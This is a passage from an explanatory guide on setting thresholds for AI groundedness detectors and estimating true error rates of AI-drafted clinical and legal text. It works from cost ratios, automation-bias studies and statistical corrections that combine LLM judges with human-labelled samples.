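If a hospital buys a better drafting tool that cuts the error rate in its drafts from 2% to 1%, the detector's flags will be right about half as often as before. Reviewers may conclude that the detector has got worse, although its miss and false-alarm rates haven't changed.

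A detector with 14% precision can still be useful. At the *VeriFact* clinicians' pace of about two and a half minutes per claim, checking the 114 flagged claims takes just under five hours and finds up to 16 errors, while checking all 1,000 claims takes about 42 hours and finds up to 20.

### A threshold from the two costs

Suppose a detector's score is calibrated, which means that among claims with a score of 5%, 5% really are unsupported. Let *q* be the score of one claim, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Passing the claim has an expected cost of q × M. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F, if a correct flag leads to a correction and costs nothing extra. Flagging is cheaper when:

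(1 − q) × F < q × M

which rearranges to:

q > F / (F + M)

The threshold is 50% if a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, 10% if it is nine times as harmful, and 1/51, or about 2%, if it is 50 times as harmful.

That last figure is close to the prevalence in the example above, so an auditor who knew nothing about the individual claims would find it barely worthwhile to check them all. The detector changes this:

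| Policy for the 1,000 claims | Misses | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass everything | 20 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Check everything by hand | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| Check what the detector flags | 4 | 98 | 298 |

Most of the saving comes from the 882 supported claims that nobody has to read.

The rule assumes that reviewers correct every error they are shown. If they correct only a share *h*, a flag prevents only that share of the loss, and the threshold becomes F / (F + h × M). If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm and reviewers correct half of the flagged errors, the threshold rises from about 2% to about 4%. Alarm fatigue lowers *h* as the number of flags grows, so a very low threshold can leave more errors in the text than a moderate one. For example, if the detector flags 16 errors and reviewers act on 90% of correct flags, they will fix about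 14. If a lower threshold catches 19 errors but the extra false alarms reduce that share to 60%, they will fix about 11.

### Scores that are not probabilities

Many detectors' scores aren't calibrated, so applying the 2% rule to them directly can give bad results. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 claims a score of 1%, but 5% of them are unsupported. All 1,000 pass, and the 50 misses do as much harm as 2,500 false alarms. Flagging all the claims would have caused 950 false alarms and no misses.

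A detector trained on equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims gives scores that are too high for an audit where errors are rare. The correction is:

true odds = score odds × p / (1 − p)

At a prevalence of 2%, a true probability of 1/51 corresponds to a score of about 0.495, so the common default threshold of 0.5 happens to be almost exactly right for someone who considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 10%, the right threshold for that person would be about 0.15. This correction for prevalence works only if supported and unsupported claims each have the same distribution of scores in the audit as they did in training.

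The safer method is to label some local claims, try several thresholds, and choose the one with the lowest total of M × misses + F × false alarms. This works without calibration as long as scores tend to be higher for unsupported claims, but it needs many labels when the best threshold is low. If 3% of the claims in some range of scores are unsupported, a sample of 100 from that range will contain at most one unsupported claim about a fifth of the time, and the auditor may wrongly decide that the range is safe to pass.

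Some judges produce so few distinct scores that users can't make small adjustments to the threshold. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge a list of facts to check and asked for one score per note, it produced only four different scores across 198 notes.

### Comparing operating points for clinical notes

On the clinical benchmark of planted omissions, the fact-listing pipeline caught 24.6% of omissions with 2.7% false alarms, and the single prompt caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms.

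Moving from the pipeline to the single prompt gains 12.3 points of detection and adds 3.5 points of false alarms. The single prompt is better when:

M / F > (0.035 / 0.123) × (1 − p) / p

If 30% of notes have an omission, the more sensitive option is better when a miss is more than about 0.7 times as bad as a false alarm. If 2% do, a miss has to be more than about 14 times as bad.

Fox and colleagues also report that both rates fall sharply when the single prompt flags only notes it scores below 9, instead of below 10. Both rise when the pipeline flags missing facts of moderate importance as well as critical ones. The table adds these two points, along with the options of flagging nothing and reading everything, and shows when each option has the lowest cost. It is meant as an illustration and does not provide a recommendation for real notes.

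| Policy | Omissions caught | Clean notes flagged | Cheapest if a miss costs, at 30% prevalence | Cheapest if a miss costs, at 2% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag nothing | 0% | 0% | under 0.15 | under 3 |
| Single prompt, score below 9 | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.15 to 0.4 | 3 to 9 |
| Pipeline, critical facts | 24.6% | 2.7% | 0.4 to 0.7 | 9 to 14 |
| Single prompt, score below 10 | 36.9% | 6.2% | 0.7 to 3.1 | 14 to 65 |
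| Pipeline, critical and moderate facts | 59.0% | 35.7% | 3.1 to 3.7 | 65 to 77 |
| Read every note | 100% | 100% | over 3.7 | over 77 |

*Costs of a miss are in false alarms. The last row assumes that the reader finds every omission.*

If omissions are common and a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm, neither method is good enough to replace reading every note. Detectors this weak are most useful when errors are rare.

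These figures are rough. The two false-alarm rates come from 3 and 7 false alarms among 112 clean notes. On real notes from commercial scribes, both methods flagged far more notes, both with and without errors, and using those rates raises the break-even points from 0.7 and 14 to about 1.5 and 32.

The comparison also assumes that every false alarm takes the same time to clear. But a reviewer can probably clear the pipeline's flags faster, because they show which fact is missing. If clearing a false alarm took one minute with the pipeline and five with the single prompt, then at 2% prevalence the single prompt would be better only if missing an error were worse than losing about 113 minutes of a reviewer's time. If every false alarm took one minute, that figure would be 14 minutes.

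### The cost ratios inside balanced accuracy and F1

Choosing a threshold by maximising balanced accuracy implicitly sets the relative weight of misses and false alarms. With 20 unsupported claims and 980 supported ones, one miss lowers sensitivity by 5 points, while one false alarm lowers specificity by about 0.1 points, so a miss counts 49 times as much. In a benchmark where half the claims are unsupported, the two count equally. The general ratio is (1 − p) / p, where p is the proportion of claims that are unsupported, so it doesn't reflect how much harm a miss does to a patient or a client.

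F1 weighs missed errors against false alarms in a less obvious ratio. It equals twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flags plus the number of unsupported claims. Flagging one more claim with probability *q* of being unsupported adds 2*q* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. F1 rises only if 2*q* exceeds the current F1, so the best threshold for *q* is half the highest F1 the detector can reach.

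| Best F1 | Threshold | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3 |
| 0.24 | 12% | about 7 |

Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 therefore assigns a lower cost to each miss when the detector is better, which makes no sense as a policy. That threshold would match a 50-to-1 cost ratio only if the detector's best F1 were about 0.04. Both measures can still be useful for comparing detectors on the same benchmark, but a hospital or law firm should set its threshold using its own costs.

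### Weighting misses by severity

Some missed errors do much more harm than others, and a single figure for all of them hides this. If missing a wrong dose is as bad as 500 false alarms and missing a wrong appointment date is as bad as 5, the thresholds are about 0.2% and 17%. A detector that can identify the type of claim can use a different threshold for each.

Severity can also change which detector is better. The single prompt caught 58.9% of critical omissions and the pipeline 39.7%, a wider gap than for omissions overall. If only critical omissions matter, and 2% of notes have one while the rest are complete, the two detectors break even when a miss is as bad as about 9 false alarms, down from 14.

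These weights are only as reliable as the severity grades. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the same details without a written standard, the models' agreement (kappa) was only 0.18. With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set. An organisation should define "critical" in writing before it tunes a threshold, and test the definition by having clinicians or lawyers grade some examples.

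### Ordering, blocking and certifying

The error rates that a user can tolerate depend on what happens after the verdict:

| Use | Effect of a false alarm | Effect of a miss | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering human review | A reader checks a sound claim | The error waits, or escapes if nobody reads that far | Errors rank near the top |
| Blocking or rewriting text | The user loses sound text | The error reaches the user | Very few false alarms |
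| Certifying text as clean | A person reads a sound text | The error goes out with an assurance | Very few misses |

Detector errors matter least when the detector is used to order outputs for human review, because a person makes every final decision. A detector can work well for this even if only 14% of its flags are correct.

When a system blocks flagged claims automatically, no reviewer can dismiss the false alarms. At 2% prevalence, the hypothetical detector would withhold 98 sound claims to stop 16 bad ones. Automatic rewriting has the same problem. In the repair study by Mulakkayala and colleagues, most flags were wrong, and the researchers didn't test whether readers were better off with the repaired answers.

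Certifying that a note has no omissions is the hardest task. If 30% of notes have an omission, a note that the single-prompt method passes still has a 22% chance of having one. To lower that chance to 1% at the same false-alarm rate, the method would have to catch about 98% of the notes with omissions, instead of the 37% it catches now.

### Whether an "all clear" makes people check less

The best evidence comes from radiology. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, showed radiologists the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, first without AI and then with results that supposedly came from AI programs. The researchers had chosen these results and labelled four of the cancers "normal". The radiologists failed to recommend follow-up for these four in 2.7% of readings without AI, and in 20.7% to 33.0% of readings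 with the false "normal" result. The rate was lowest when the supposed AI also drew a box around suspicious areas in the images it labelled abnormal.

The analysis included only five radiologists, so each rate is based on about 20 readings. The session without AI also always came first. But an earlier mammography study that the paper cites found an effect in the same direction. When a detection program missed a cancer, 21% of readers using the program reported cancer, compared with 46% of readers without it.

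Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Only some of the wrong suggestions were false reassurances, so the experiment measures trust in AI advice in general.

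For text, the evidence is less direct. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against documents. Retrieved passages and explanations written by a language model both made them faster, but the explanations also made them rely more on the answers and miss more of the incorrect ones. But warnings and interfaces for checking often improve error detection, according to *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). None of these studies tested how people respond when a groundedness detector flags nothing in a clinical note or a brief, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

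Marking unflagged text as checked can do more harm when the detector's sensitivity is lower. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches half of all errors, and corrects 90% of those that a detector flags. If the detector's sensitivity is 80%, the reviewer corrects at least 72% of all errors, even without reading the unflagged text. With the single prompt's sensitivity of 36.9%, the flags lead to corrections of only 33%, so the reviewer must also catch more than about 27% of the unflagged errors to do better than when working alone. A detector with low sensitivity should therefore show its flags without marking the remaining text as checked.

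## Estimating the true error rate from a detector and a small human sample

Auditors often need an error rate rather than a verdict on each claim. A hospital choosing between two AI scribes, for example, wants to know what share of each scribe's claims are unsupported. The share that a detector flags is a poor estimate of that rate. If 2% of claims are unsupported, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 11.4% of all claims, and most of the claims it flags are supported.

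### Correcting the flagged share

Let *p* be the true rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. Since the false-alarm rate is 1 − *c*, the earlier formula for the share flagged becomes:

flagged = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1) × p

Solving for *p* gives:

p = (flagged + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.114 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.014 / 0.70 = 2%, which is the true rate.

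The answer depends heavily on the specificity. Suppose the 90% comes from a benchmark and the detector's specificity on the hospital's notes is different:

| Specificity on the hospital's notes | Corrected rate |
|---:|---:|
| 88% | −0.9% |
| 89% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 2.0% |
| 91% | 3.4% |
| 92% | 4.7% |

*11.4% of claims flagged, 80% sensitivity.*

A negative rate is impossible, so an auditor who gets one knows something is wrong, but an estimate of 3.4% gives no such sign. When errors are rare, sensitivity matters much less than specificity. Lowering the assumed sensitivity from 80% to 60% raises the estimate only from 2.0% to 2.8%. False-alarm rates in Godbole and Jia's tests ranged from 2% to 65% across detectors and datasets, so an auditor can't assume that a specificity borrowed from a benchmark is accurate to within a percentage point or two.

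Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for language-model judges. They show that it stays accurate when the labelled and audited sets have different true rates, as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. They consider this assumption reasonable if the judge and its prompt don't change. But sensitivity also depends on the share of errors that are hard to spot, which can change even when the judge and prompt don't.

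The correction can also be used in reverse to test whether a system meets a target. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of outputs the judge flags. If the true failure rate must not exceed 2%, the detector in the example should flag no more than 11.4% of outputs, before allowing for sampling error.

Even error rates measured specifically to correct a detector's results can rest on very few mistakes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 human-labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. Its false-alarm rate is therefore based on three mistakes, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of about 1% to 9%. The researchers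 carried this uncertainty through to their corrected estimates, but they also had to assume that GPT-5.4's error rates were constant across all 65,704 pairs. Resampling the labelled pairs can't check that assumption.

Using the same judge error rates for two systems can reverse a comparison between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The correction divides by *s* + *c* − 1, which is small when the judge is weak, so it magnifies such a mismatch.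 For Gemma, *s* + *c* − 1 was only 0.09. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates on each system separately before using shared rates.

### Prediction-powered inference

An auditor can avoid borrowing error rates by labelling a random sample of the audited claims. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, describe a general method for combining such a sample with a model's predictions. For an error rate, it works like this:

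1. Run the detector on every claim.
2. Have people label a random sample.
3. Calculate the detector's average error on that sample and subtract it from the share flagged overall.

If *d* is 1 for a claim the detector flags and *h* is 1 for a claim that people call unsupported, and both are 0 otherwise, the estimate is:

rate = (average of d over all claims) − (average of d − h over the sample)

Suppose the detector checks 100,000 claims and flags 11.4% of them, and people label 1,000 of the 100,000. In a typical sample, the detector wrongly flags 98 claims and misses 4 errors. It therefore overstates the error rate by 94 claims in 1,000, or 9.4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 11.4% − 9.4% = 2.0%.

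Now suppose the specificity on these claims is 92%, so the true rate is 4.7%. The sample would typically contain about 76 false alarms and 9 misses. The correction shrinks to 6.7 points, which gives an estimate of 4.7%. The auditor gets the right answer without knowing the detector's sensitivity or specificity, because the sample reflects how the detector behaves on this material.

The method works with any detector, however bad, but the human-labelled sample has to be drawn at random from the material being audited. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate becomes biased if the labelled claims have a different true error rate from that material. A sample of last year's notes, or of notes that someone found suspicious, is therefore unsuitable.

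### When the detector saves labels

The auditor could also ignore the detector and report the share of the sample that people called unsupported. Prediction-powered inference is worth using only if it gives a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' examples, it required 189 labelled images to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, while using human labels alone required 449.

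When errors are rare, the basic method can do worse than human labels alone. In the example, 98% of the human labels are the same, so they vary little. The detector's errors vary much more because it falsely flags one claim in ten, and estimating their average precisely takes more labels.

A tuned version, often called PPI++, fixes this by giving the detector less weight:

rate = (share of the sample that people call unsupported) + λ × (share flagged overall − share of the sample flagged)

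If the sample happens to contain too many flagged claims, it probably also contains too many unsupported ones, so the formula lowers the estimate. Setting λ to 0 ignores the detector, and setting it to 1 gives the basic method. The best value in the example is about 0.14.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples the tuned method is at least as precise as the basic one, which is at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen. Their formulas give the number of labels that each method needs to match 1,000 human labels used alone, assuming the detector has scored a very large collection:

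| Unsupported claims | Sensitivity / specificity | Rogan-Gladen | Basic method | Tuned method |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 80% / 90% | 9,500 | 4,800 | 900 |
| 10% | 80% / 90% | 2,200 | 1,170 | 690 |
| 30% | 80% / 90% | 1,080 | 620 | 520 |
| 2% | 95% / 99% | 620 | 550 | 380 |

When 2% of claims are unsupported, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity saves at most about one human label in ten. The Rogan-Gladen correction makes sense at that rate only if the labels already exist, for instance from an earlier audit of very similar material. Lee and colleagues derived the condition under which a judge corrected this way beats human labels alone. At the same 2% rate, it implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 98% on both.

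Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used 10% of the human choices as labels, which gave 41 to 49 labelled comparisons per sample. The 90% confidence intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method. An ordinary interval from that many human labels alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, may have contributed almost nothing.

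### A limit on the savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, with yes/no labels and a random sample, no estimator that is right on average can avoid this limit. If *r* is the correlation between the detector's labels and the human ones, the detector can make each human label worth at most 1 / (1 − r²) human labels. For the 80%/90% detector at 2% prevalence, r² is about 0.095, so 1,000 human labels are worth at most about 1,100.

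They also proved a simpler limit for judges that are no better than the model they evaluate. The condition is:

0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with people ≤ evaluated model's score

Under this condition, r² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of the labels. In a groundedness audit, the evaluated model's score is the share of its claims that are supported. If that share is 98%, the limit applies to every detector that agrees with people between 50% and 98% of the time. This includes the 80%/90% detector, which agrees 89.8% of the time. The 95%/99% detector agrees 98.9% of the time, which is why it can save more than half the labels in the table. To exceed the limit, a detector must make mistakes less often than the drafting system does, which gets harder as drafting systems improve.

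Dorner and colleagues tested yes/no judgements on question answering and chatbot comparisons. The gain stayed below two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no answers helped somewhat, so an auditor should keep the detector's scores. Samples that deliberately include more flagged claims can do better, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

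### Adjusting the threshold instead

Godbole and Jia tested two simpler corrections with MiniCheck 7B on the four parts of RAGTruth. They used human labels for one of the six text-generating systems to set the correction, then estimated the error rates of the other five. "Adjusted counts" is the Rogan-Gladen formula. The alternative was to move the detector's threshold until the flagged share matched the human error rate on the labelled system. They also tried the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy. The table gives the average error of the estimates, in percentage points:

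| Part of RAGTruth | No correction | Adjusted counts | Threshold matched to the error rate | Threshold with the best balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Adjusted counts made the estimates worse on three of the four parts. The estimates were worst when the labelled system was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made the fewest errors. On the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, they were then off by an average of 65.6 points, because there were so few unsupported claims from which to estimate the detector's sensitivity. Godbole and Jia advise against labelling the system that makes the fewest errors.

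Matching the threshold to the error rate helped everywhere, but it relies on misses and false alarms cancelling out, which happens at only one prevalence. Suppose 10% of the labelled system's claims are unsupported, and at the chosen threshold the detector has 55% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 5.5% + 4.5% = 10% of the claims, which matches the true rate. On a system with 2% unsupported claims, it would flag 6%, three times the true rate. The method is therefore safest for systems with error rates similar to the labelled system's, and even in these tests the worst estimate for business descriptions was off by an average of 13.1 points. Because the threshold is chosen only to get the total right, it may also be a poor choice for finding individual errors.

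### Why unflagged claims need checking

Labelling only the flagged claims can't establish the true error rate, because it doesn't show how many errors the detector missed. In a batch of 1,000 claims with 114 flags, reviewers might find that 16 of the flags are right. If the detector missed 4 errors, the true error rate is 2% and the detector's sensitivity is 80%. If it missed 44, the true error rate is 6% and its sensitivity is 27%.

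But the auditor doesn't have to sample flagged and unflagged claims in proportion. In stratified sampling, people label a random sample from each group, and the auditor weights the results by the size of each group:

rate = (share flagged × error rate among flagged) + (share passed × error rate among passed)

In the example, the estimated error rate is 0.114 × 14% + 0.886 × 0.45% ≈ 2.0%. With 1,000 labels, the estimate is most precise when about 400 are for flagged claims and 600 for passed ones. This gives the same precision as 2,000 labels from a simple random sample, a much larger gain than the tuned method's 10%.

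An evaluator can use the detector's score to sort outputs into finer groups, such as narrow passes and confident passes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a model's failure rate from a few human labels and many judge labels. One version of its method allows the judge's error rates to differ between groups.

The stratified sample still gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate. Among 600 claims the detector passed, people would typically find about three unsupported ones. If they find three, the error rate among passed claims could be from about 0.1% to 1.5%. Even with an exact figure for the share of correct flags, the detector's sensitivity could then be from about 55% to 95%.

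### How many claims to label

These are approximate sample sizes for a simple random sample when 2% of claims are unsupported, using 95% confidence:

| What the auditor wants to establish | Claims that count | Random claims to label |
|---|---:|---:|
| The true rate, to within 1 point | all | 750 |
| The true rate, to within half a point | all | 3,000 |
| A false-alarm rate of about 10%, to within 2 points | 864 supported | 880 |
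| A miss rate of about 20%, to within 5 points | 246 unsupported | 12,300 |
| A miss rate below about 1% | 300 unsupported, none missed | 15,000 |

In the last row, a detector that misses 1% of errors has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of catching 300 in a row. A perfect result on 300 errors is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1%. If 2% of claims are errors, finding 300 of them means checking about 300 / 0.02 = 15,000 random claims, which would take about 625 hours at the *VeriFact* clinicians' pace.

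Reviewers would find 300 errors much sooner by checking only flagged claims, one in seven of which is unsupported, but those errors can't be used to measure the miss rate because the detector has already caught them. Planting errors also reduces the reviewing needed, but it measures the miss rate only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Most organisations can review enough claims to estimate how often their drafts are wrong, but few can review enough to show that a detector almost never misses an error.

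The table also assumes that claims are independent, but claims from the same note often share an error, such as a misheard drug name. If the correlation between claims in a note is 0.1 and the auditor labels all 20 claims in each note, the sample has to be 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large. Labelling a few claims from each of many notes requires fewer labels, although annotators have to read more sources. The confidence interval should also account for the grouping. The study of AI reviewers, for example, resampled whole papers rather than individual pairs.

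### Errors in the human labels

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Suppose 2% of claims are unsupported, and annotators miss 30% of those and wrongly mark 2% of the supported ones. The annotators will mark 0.7 × 2% + 0.02 × 98% ≈ 3.4% of claims as unsupported. Prediction-powered inference would converge to about 3.4%, and adding labels would narrow the confidence interval around that figure without moving it closer to the true 2%.

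When errors are rare, the annotators' false alarms distort the estimate most. In this example, they account for more than half of the claims marked unsupported. Having a second person recheck all the claims marked unsupported, without seeing the detector's verdict, takes little time because there are few of them. But if nobody rechecks the claims marked supported, the estimate will probably be too low. It would be 1.4% if the recheck removed every false alarm but the missed errors remained.

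The Rogan-Gladen formula can correct for annotators' mistakes as well as detectors'. With the annotators' sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 98%, it corrects an observed error rate of 3.4% to 2%. But the auditor would need to know both rates for these annotators on this material, and a specificity of 99% instead of 98% would change the corrected error rate to 3.4%.
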